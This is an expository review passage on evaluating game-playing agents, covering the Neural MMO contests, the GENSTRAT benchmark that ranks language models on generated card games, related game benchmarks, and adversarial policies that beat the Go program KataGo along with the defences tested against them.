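Melee is the best style in the first field and the worst in the last, though each of the three teams plays the same way throughout. More matches would make these percentages more precise, but the percentages would still depend on the field.

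A rating also has no fixed zero. Adding 200 points to every rating changes no prediction about who will beat whom, so ratings from different contests can't be compared directly. The 2021 platform reduced this problem by fixing its combat bot's rating at 1,500. But the bot provides little information about how much stronger a policy is if that policy almost always beats it. The rules also changed between contests, and a bot written for foraging and fighting has no code for the market. An entrant named passerby won the first 2022 contest and reached the top three in the second, but those results don't show whether its policy had become better or worse.

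Opponents change during a contest. The organisers ran weekly tournaments with the latest submissions, and entrants could watch replays and revise their policies in between, so rivals responded to one another over weeks as well as within matches. This adaptation stops when the contest ends. Chen and colleagues released 20 of the submitted policies, and the organisers of the 2023 contest published the winners' code and trained networks. Later researchers can still test against them, but the policies are now fixed, like Melting Pot's co-players.

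None of the contests tested the winners against an opponent trained to beat them. With 16 teams, the result of such a test would also have depended on whom the other teams attacked, but it could still have revealed an obvious weakness that no competitor had tried to exploit.

### From contests to training speed

Contests on this scale need a lot of computing and technical support. Choe and colleagues report that, after six months of preparation, the 2023 organisers lost 90% of the support they had been promised. The organisers had to rewrite the evaluation during the contest and effectively drop a separate track on designing curricula.

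Suarez has since concentrated on PufferLib, an open-source collection of fast environments and training tools developed at his company, PufferAI. Neural MMO 2, written in Python, simulated about 3,000 agent steps a second on one processor core. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) presents Neural MMO 3, a version written in C that simulates more than a million. The largest training run on it lasted 640 billion steps, equivalent to about 12,000 years of play, and took 80 hours on six consumer graphics cards. That is at least 29,000 times as many steps as each of the top 2023 competition entries had when the organisers retrained them (15 to 22 million).

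Researchers now use Neural MMO mainly to develop training methods. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes using it to test networks of two to three million parameters, which are too large for the company's fastest experiments with simple arcade games. PufferAI treats a sweep, a large set of training runs with different settings, as its basic unit of computation. Sweeps show which settings and algorithms lead to faster learning, and they don't require opponents from other laboratories. The same speed would greatly reduce the computing time needed to train new opponents against a frozen policy.

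## GENSTRAT: generated card games for ranking language models

Most of the systems described so far train agents inside the worlds they generate. A large language model has finished most of its training before it is tested, and its training text includes poker manuals, chess openings and sometimes the test answers. A high score at a famous game may therefore come from remembering how other people played it. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *GENSTRAT* with a program that generates new two-player card games on demand. They rank language models by having them play these games against each other.

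### From a seed to a rulebook

All the games are zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, like Kuhn poker, a three-card game that game theorists use as a minimal example. The generator starts from a seed, a whole number that fixes all its random choices. It first randomly chooses the order of the phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at cards, with branches that depend on what has happened. It then chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order, the conditions on each branch and the scoring of the final hands. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how often complicated features appear.

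The program combines the rule text of each component into an English rulebook of about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Anyone with the seed and the stored settings can rebuild the same game.

Many random combinations make poor games, so the program plays 2,000 deals of each with random moves. It rejects a game if any of these is true:

- Random play takes more than ten moves per player on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
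- More than 40% of the conditions are almost always true or almost always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
- A branch can never happen.

The filters passed 2,000 of 12,351 seeds, or about 16%. They keep games that are playable and fairly balanced between the seats, but only the tournament can show whether better players win more.

### One generated game

In the game from seed 4643, the deck has a ten, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three into the pot and receives three cards. Some hands give a player a secret position, which lets them look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. If there is a second round, each player may first look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. Each player then draws a card,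 and bets are fixed at one chip.

After the betting, if either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and chips change hands depending on the combination of choices. If the player who bets first holds a king, both players may swap a random card with the opponent. At the end, the higher-scoring hand takes the pot. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, with 11 for a jack, 12 for a queen and 13 for a king, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. Two jacks, a queen and a king score 47, and the other four cards in the deck score 42.

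Dealing six of the eight cards leaves two, so the draw before the second round empties the deck. Each player can then work out the opponent's entire hand from their own four cards, though the rulebook doesn't spell this out. A look bought just before the draw is therefore not worth risking a chip. A player who notices this can also plan the first bet around what both sides will soon know.

### Five kinds of difficulty

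Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 games from the pool of 2,000 by repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen, so the 50 are more varied than a random sample would be. They then measured each game on five axes by simulating play with simple programs, without using any results from language models.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale |
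| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on hidden cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a simple search program gains by taking its own cards into account |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one |

For temporal contingency, they replay each legal action under the same 360 possible futures and split the variance of the results into three parts:

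$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_c + V_{a\times c}$$

$V_a$ is the part due to some actions being better on average, and $V_c$ is the part due to luck that affects all actions alike. $V_{a\times c}$ is the part due to different actions being better in different futures. Temporal contingency is $V_{a\times c}/V_{\text{total}}$, averaged over the decisions players face.

The following invented example has two equally likely futures and shows the player's chip lead at the end of the deal.

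| Action | Future 1 | Future 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Check | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The total variance is 8. Of this, 4 comes from the first future being better on average, and the other 4 comes from betting being better in the first future and checking being better in the second. The score is therefore 0.5. If betting beat checking by the same amount in both futures, the score would be 0.

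A future in this calculation includes the cards the opponent already holds, although the name of the axis suggests planning ahead. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game consisting of one guess about a hidden coin would get the maximum score of 1.

The opponent axis also has a narrow meaning. A third of the time, the simulated opponent moves at random, and otherwise it uses a strategy from the better half of 200 randomly generated ones. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by knowing which of these opponents it faced. On every game, the gain was within 0.05 payoff standard deviations of zero. The axis therefore doesn't show how much understanding a skilled opponent would matter.

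### The tournament and its rating

Twelve language models from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini and Gemma), Anthropic (Claude), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) took part. Nine played one another in April and May 2026. Three newer models joined in September and each played three to five opponents.

At the start of a match, a model receives the rulebook. On each turn it sees its cards, the chips, the events it is allowed to know about and a list of legal actions, and replies with one action. Two models play each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefits from better cards. Each pair played up to 20 deals per game in this way, for a total of 40,412 matches after failed ones were removed.

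The rating gives each model a strength $\alpha$ in chips per game. For a match between models $i$ and $j$,

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 0$$

where $y$ is the number of chips $i$ gains minus the number $j$ gains, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the result that the ratings don't explain. Winning three chips from an opponent gives a margin of six, so a rating gap of one chip means an average win of half a chip. GPT-5.4 has a rating of +0.64 and Llama 3.3 70B one of −2.56, which predicts a margin of 3.20 between them. Their average margin when they met was 3.22.

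The table gives the ratings on all 50 games and on the eight hardest, with 95% intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks the models added in September.

| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
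| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 (−0.23 to 0.45) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 (−0.61 to 0.07) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
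| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

The results support three tiers better than they support an exact order. The first tier has six models and the others have three each. When Shadarevian and colleagues removed any one game and recalculated, models changed places only within their tier. GPT-6 Astra may not be better than the three models below it. Claude Fable 5.1 beat the higher-rated GPT-5.4 by an average margin of 0.44 when they met, but that result is not statistically significant.

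The models' order also depends on scoring by chips. A rating based only on who won each deal had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the chip-based rating, because it ranks models higher if they win often by small amounts. Shadarevian and colleagues chose chips because the instructions told the models to maximise them. The chip-based rating is an average over games, so a model can make up for a bad game with a very good one, which XLand's percentiles did not allow.

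A rating depends on which models entered, as a rank in the Neural MMO contests does. Adding the three September models lowered GPT-5.4's rating from 0.86 to 0.64, although its play had not changed. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 0.50 to 0.48, so differences between ratings are easier to compare over time than the ratings themselves.

### Why the gap widens on hard games

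The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips on all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, 1.7 times as large. The gap in the table still roughly doubles, from 1.27 to 2.74, without Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, so that model only partly explains the increase.

Part of this result follows from how "hardest" was defined. Shadarevian and colleagues combined the five axes into one score, weighting each axis by how the models' own results changed along it, so high-scoring games are the kind on which these models' results tend to differ more. To check whether this explained the whole gap, they also picked the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that doesn't use model results, and the gap was still 5.2 chips.

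Margins could also widen because harder games have larger stakes. Dividing each margin by the typical variation in that game's payoff reduced the increase from 1.7 times to 1.35 times, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.50. Margins still widened under both checks, but by less than the headline figure.

On the easiest third of the games, GPT-6 Astra's rating was −0.03, below Gemma 4 31B's. Easy games don't distinguish strong models well, much as Hillis's easiest test sequences could not distinguish good sorting networks from one another. Unlike a fixed set, the generator can produce harder games when this happens, by loosening the limits on their complexity.

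An earlier version of the paper, by Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), covered nine models, more than 36,000 matches and six axes, including risk and "brittleness". It reported that GPT-5 and Claude were noticeably more erratic than Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that their advantage changed more between similar games. The latest version measures this in a new way that removes sampling noise. The top-tier April models now score between 0.08 and 0.12, but the measure can't resolve differences smaller than about 0.1, so the earlier contrast between top models is not a safe basis for choosing between them. Llama 3.3 70B still stands out, at 0.35.

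### New games and other kinds of games

To test whether the ranking would hold on new games, Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten more from the generator and recorded a predicted order for ten models before any of them played. Across 440 matches, the predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.96. On ten generated card games with no betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

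They also used the same engine to build six games outside the generator's betting family. The first three in the table are card games.

| New game | What players do | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives, steal cards and make accusations | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Pick cards from a shared market | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Decide when to end the game with a claim that may be a bluff | 0.84 |
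| Board game | Move pieces on a hexagonal board that they can only partly see | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete as sellers over several periods | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract with four terms | 0.82 |

Combining all six raised the correlation to 0.95. This is strong evidence that the ranking measures more than skill at betting. In the last two games, the players can gain together, so the result extends a little beyond games of pure conflict. But in the bargaining game, the total value that two players created correlated less with the ranking (0.54) than the value each claimed for itself (0.82).

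Models that are better at everything would also rank in the same order on every game. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this explanation with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They used a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree after removing what both share with a third. If $x$ is the ranking on the 50 games, $y$ the ranking on the six new games and $z$ the LMArena ranking, it is

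$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The published correlations are 0.95 for $xy$, 0.75 for $xz$ (from eleven models rather than ten) and 0.72 for $yz$. Putting them into the formula gives about 0.89, close to the 0.90 that Shadarevian and colleagues report. The benchmark therefore predicts results on new games better than LMArena does.

However, the interval around 0.90 is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models. LMArena is also a weak control, since voters may reward a pleasant style or a clear explanation. A mathematics or programming test might overlap more with the skills that win card games, so controlling for it could leave less for GENSTRAT to explain.

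The ranking also predicts a model's tier better than its exact place. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market game, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Someone choosing between top models for a particular kind of game would need to test them on that game.

### Freshness and memorised solutions

If a test uses the same games every year, solutions to them can end up in later models' training data. A model can then score well without working anything out, and nobody outside the developer can easily tell. Newly generated games almost completely prevent this, because nobody has had the chance to publish or memorise a solution.

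Fresh games still reward general knowledge, as Shadarevian and colleagues intend. A model that has read about poker knows that players sometimes bluff, and applying that idea to an unfamiliar game is part of the skill they are testing. They also checked whether the strong models ranked highly because they recognised poker, which should have given them their biggest advantage on games similar to Kuhn poker or Leduc poker, another small research game. The strong models' lead instead grew by about 0.3 chips for each standard deviation of distance from those games. After controlling for the five axes, distance made almost no difference.

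The protection lasts only while the games are new. Once the 50 games and their results are public, a developer could include them in training, so later tests should use new seeds. A developer could also train a model on thousands of other games from the same generator. No single solution would carry over, but the model would learn the generator's regularities, just as a maze-solving agent can learn those of one maze generator. The six games from outside the betting family offer some protection against this, but they use the same engine and rulebook style.

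Generated rulebooks can also contain mistakes that nobody has had time to notice. Checks on GENSTRAT found an engine bug that affected about 1% of matches, and missing or misleading details in 34 of the 50 rulebooks. Some, for example, omitted the fact that an auction prize was a random card. Shadarevian and colleagues corrected these problems and replayed a selection of the matches. In the four games they replayed in full, no model moved by more than one rank.

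One of GENSTRAT's checks has a language model rebuild a game from its rulebook alone, then compares the rebuilt game with the engine. To test this check, the researchers planted 68 harmful rule changes in the engine, and the comparison exposed 66 of them. People then needed to review only the discrepancies, which keeps the work manageable as the number of games grows.

### Play against exact equilibria

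Matches between models show which is stronger but not how good either one is. For 27 of the 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues computed a Nash equilibrium, exactly in 26 cases and almost exactly in the other. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. No model beat the equilibrium, as the theory predicts.

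Breaking even here shows that the strong models avoided actions that lose against perfect play, but not whether another opponent could exploit them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against the equilibrium mixture but loses to an opponent who always plays paper.

Shadarevian and colleagues also measured regret for 66,306 individual decisions on 24 of the solved games. Regret is the number of chips an action loses compared with the best action, assuming the rest of the deal follows the equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest models as a group had zero regret on 98% of decisions in the easiest third of the benchmark and 93% in the hardest, while the share for the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. Only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score, so GPT-6 Astra's result comes mostly from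 easier games.

Equilibrium play often requires randomness, such as bluffing some of the time. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions that required randomness, and no model matched the equilibrium probabilities. The strongest models nearly always repeated one action, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations.

They then calculated how much a best response could gain from this predictability if the model played the equilibrium everywhere else. The gain averaged 0.13 chips per deal against the weakest models and 0.06 against the top tier, and was 0.02 against GPT-6 Astra. These figures resemble exploitability but leave out every other kind of mistake.

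### When it pays to know the opponent

Every match is a single deal, and the models have no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they are playing. The only evidence of an opponent's habits is therefore the few actions it takes in that deal. This format suits a test of planning with hidden cards but gives models almost no chance to learn from an opponent.

The game from seed 4968 shows why this matters. It has three cards, and everyone knows who holds the queen, so an opponent who bets must hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the king always bets and the jack bluffs with probability 9/13, so about 41% of bets are bluffs, and the holder of the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out in their written reasoning.

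Most of the other models hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 was right to fold with the queen against them. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, and lost six chips on each bluff. Its rating on this game was −0.95. Equilibrium reasoning limits losses to a perfect opponent, but a player who knew that Llama always called would have stopped bluffing.

Across the 50 games, the gap between the top six models and the weakest three was 1.89 chips larger in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the third with the lowest. The gap shrank as opponent dependence rose, but this may partly reflect easier games, because games with high opponent dependence also tend to be small (opponent dependence and state space size have a correlation of −0.50).

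A language model also graded the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Models that analysed their own cards more carefully won more chips on games where private information mattered most, as did models that planned more carefully on games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent brought no comparable gain on games with high opponent dependence. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that in single deals such reasoning "does not yet pay off". The finding is observational. It may also reflect the games as much as the models, because they calculated that a player would gain almost nothing from knowing a simulated opponent.

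GENSTRAT also includes an experiment in which knowing the opponent could help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote complete strategies as computer programs for both seats in 20 games. Five models played against these programs with the full strategy added to the rulebook, and three of the five also played without seeing it. On the same deals, seeing the strategy raised the average margin by 0.72 chips, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.30.

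For five of these games, the researchers could compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. They converted each result into an efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{result}-\text{worst}}{\text{best}-\text{worst}}$$

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

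Values above 1 arise from sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited an opponent's plan almost perfectly once they knew it. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranked model in the tournament, reached 0.97. Llama did no better with the plan than without it.

Finding a best response to a written strategy is a demanding calculation, but playing against a stranger also requires inferring the strategy from the opponent's moves, which is harder. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could do this over repeated deals. The opponent programs were also fixed, so none changed its play after a model exploited it.

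### Three other benchmarks with games that can be extended

Several other benchmarks for language models use games that a program or a model can extend. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, in which a language model invents the games. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a library of arcade games for language models, and *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a large war game.

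| Benchmark | Who writes the games | Who opposes the model | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENSTRAT | A program with random choices | Other language models | Chips per game |
| gg-bench | OpenAI's o1 model | Agents trained by self-play | Win rate |
| GVGAI-LLM | Mostly people, in a language that also allows generated games and levels | Programmed enemies or none | Average of wins, reward, speed and useful steps |
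| RTSGameBench | People, with a system of language models that adds more | The game's built-in players | Win rate |

For gg-bench, o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks and the code for each game for $1,162. The researchers removed games that crashed, never ended or needed too much compute. They used PPO to train agents for the rest and saved four versions of each during training. A game stayed only if one saved version beat another in more than 80% of their matches, which left 126 games. The losing version became the opponent for language models. The 80% rule shows that skill matters in each game and that its opponent can be beaten, neither of which GENSTRAT's filters check.

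Each language model played 30 matches of every game. Models without a separate reasoning phase, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their matches, while o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31% to 36%. The stronger saved versions averaged 91% against the same opponents. o1, which had written the games, scored highest, but the intervals of the three reasoning models overlap. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. If models learn the published games, the same process can generate new ones, though each would need newly trained opponents.

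The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games, such as those where players take turns claiming integers, rose from 20% to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because combat rules are harder to program correctly.

GVGAI-LLM contains 118 games, many of them modelled on arcade classics. At each step, the model sees the map as text, along with the rules and the possible actions, but nothing from earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini won 10% of its attempts across all the games. Nine models then played six of the games. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, winning 96% of its attempts at an escape game and 68% at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. No model ever won Boulderdash, which combines falling rocks with fast enemies, while a conventional planning program won 56% of its attempts. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026.

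The games behind these scores, and many of their levels, existed before the benchmark, so the scores don't measure performance on new games, even though endless new ones are possible. The scores also measure navigation and puzzle solving more than strategy. Enemies can chase the player, but they don't learn from its tactics.

RTSGameBench has the richest conflicts of the three. It uses the game Beyond All Reason, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. The game pauses while a model chooses its next orders, so slow responses don't put the model at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues tested duels, team matches, four-player free-for-alls and five shorter games that each emphasise one skill, such as planning for attacks announced in advance.

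Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of the eight models in the full matches. It won 100% of duels against the weakest built-in player, 43% against the middle level and 30% against the strongest. In free-for-alls, its win rates were 20%, 7% and 0%. People using the same controls won every duel and 70% of the hardest free-for-alls. Each model result comes from 30 matches, and each human result from only ten. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, and its results could be quite different.

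These win rates come from matches and mini-games that the team designed. A separate system turns a written request into a new mini-game, with language models acting as project manager, designer, developer and analyst. Kim and colleagues mainly evaluated whether the resulting games ran and behaved as requested, and found that the system got better at this as it reused its earlier work. They ran only a preliminary test of agents on the games. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more generally that researchers have good ways to check whether generated environments work correctly but have done much less to evaluate how varied, complex or realistic they are. They also found existing environments poorly suited to settings with several agents.

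Kim and colleagues also checked whether the fixed built-in players gave a sound ranking. Four control programs, all using Gemini 3.7 Flash to make decisions, played one another in 20 duels per pairing. They ranked in the same order as they had against the built-in players, and the best program won 14 of its 20 duels against the runner-up. The agreement is encouraging, but with only four programs and one language model, it does not show that different language models would rank the same way in direct matches.

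## Why a new environment is not a new opponent

GENSTRAT's card games are new to every model because a program draws them at random, regardless of who will play. This is procedural novelty, which comes from a rule that does not search for the tested agent's weaknesses. Adversarial novelty comes from an opponent or search process that looks for ways to defeat a particular agent. An agent can do well on thousands of new games and still lose every game to an opponent that has studied it.

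### An average and a minimum

Let $V(\pi,c)$ be the expected score of agent $\pi$ in circumstances $c$, which may be a level, an opponent or a combination of the two. A procedural test draws the circumstances from a probability distribution $P$ and averages the scores:

$$A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\,[V(\pi,c)]$$

The designer fixes $P$ before seeing the agent. An adversarial test instead allows a set of opponents $\Sigma$ and takes the lowest score that any of them can force:

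$$W(\pi) = \min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} V(\pi,\sigma)$$

The opponent chooses $\sigma$ after the agent has stopped changing, so $\sigma$ can depend on everything the opponent has found out about $\pi$. A different agent would usually face a different opponent.

If every opponent that $P$ can draw also belongs to $\Sigma$, then $W$ can't be higher than $A$, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. But a high $A$ puts no lower limit on $W$. For example, the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock breaks even against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, so $A$ is 0, but $W$ is −0.25.

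In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of $\pi$ is $v - W(\pi)$, where $v$ is the average result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero, so the exploitability is 0.25, as before.

### One flaw in a million games

Suppose an agent wins every game unless the game reaches one particular position, in which it always loses. Against opponents who move at random, games reach that position once in a million. The chance that a test of 10,000 such games includes it at least once is

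$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. The table shows how slowly the chance rises with the size of the test.

| Test games against random play | Chance that the flaw appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An opponent that can steer the game to the position wins every time, so the agent's worst-case score is 0 even though its average score is 0.999999.

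A tester who sees no losses in 10,000 games can say with 95% confidence that the agent loses fewer than about three in 10,000 random games. A longer test would tighten that bound, but the bound doesn't limit how often the agent loses to an opponent that aims for the flaw. Training has the same limitation, because an agent gets almost no practice at a position that occurs in one training game in a million.

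The example assumes that the opponent can always force the position. If it could do so in only half its games, it would win half of them, and a flaw that no opponent can reach doesn't lower $W$ at all. The average misleads only when something in the agent's world has a reason to look for the flaw, so for many uses it is the right measure. For example, a walking robot that falls once in a million random courses is a good walker, because rough ground doesn't change in order to trip it.

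### How far a challenge depends on the agent

Whether a challenge depends on the agent under test is separate from whether it reacts during play. The table classifies the main sources of challenge by both properties.

| Source of the challenge | Depends on the tested agent | Reacts during play | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level drawn at random | No | No | Mazes from domain randomisation |
| Level chosen by regret | Yes, among levels the generator can produce | No | ACCEL's edited mazes |
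| Fixed co-player | No | Yes | Melting Pot's bots |
| Co-player still learning | Yes, but the agent keeps changing too | Yes | Hide-and-seek teams |
| Opponent trained against the frozen agent | Yes | Yes | Attacks on Go programs |

The rows are ordered roughly from the weakest test of strategy to the strongest, but the order of the second and third is debatable because each has only one of the two properties.

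A co-player that is still learning has both properties, yet it rarely comes close to a best response, because the agent it plays against keeps changing. In hide-and-seek, the seekers had only just learned to use ramps when the hiders began to lock the ramps away. Against a frozen agent, an opponent can keep whatever works and refine it for as long as its developers can pay for the computing. GENSTRAT's trial with disclosed strategies offered the same advantage in a small game, since the opponent's whole plan was fixed and visible.

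### An opponent for a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. It picks moves by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. Gleave and others had earlier beaten simulated wrestling and kicking robots in a similar way. Those robots may have failed because they were not especially skilled, whereas KataGo was far stronger than any human.

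Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, which it could do on any position without access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so it started against an early version of KataGo that did not look ahead. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

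The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new match. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness.

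This second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

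Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner since its public release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Those players had been trying to win but hadn't searched systematically for this network's mistakes.

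The adversary could consult KataGo's network, but once it had found the weakness, a human could exploit it without that access. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without any computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. With no further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none.

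### Defences that stop the old opponent

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

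Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether a more determined effort would work. They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer continued to add attack positions to its training, and the researchers attacked the versions of December 2023 and May 2024.
- They ran nine rounds of their own in which a defender trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved defender.
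- They replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The researchers trained new adversaries after each defence. The table gives the results of the ring attacks, including the two from 2022 and 2023. The last column is the adversary's training compute divided by that of the program it attacked.

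| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

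Wang and colleagues had estimated that training the 2022 adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The lower figure of 10% comes from a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

Every defence worked against the adversaries it had been built for. In the nine-round experiment, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games, at 256 visits, against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Testing only against those old adversaries would have made it look as if the defenders were improving steadily and the problem was nearly solved, but a new adversary trained with 5% of the defender's training compute beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits.

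The extra training made the final defender better at resisting known attacks but also worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of its games against the final defender. Ordinary matches would therefore have put the two programs in the opposite order from a test with the original adversary.

Nearly all the new adversaries used some version of the ring, changing its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences slight, and an amateur can defend against practically all of the attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one version to the next. One adversary instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from recapturing. That adversary won 91% of its games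 at 512 visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the flaw arises because a network built on small neighbourhoods judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The transformer had the flaw too, which weakens this explanation. Even the original adversary, with no new training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program has little incentive to explore such positions when its opponent has the same strength and habits.

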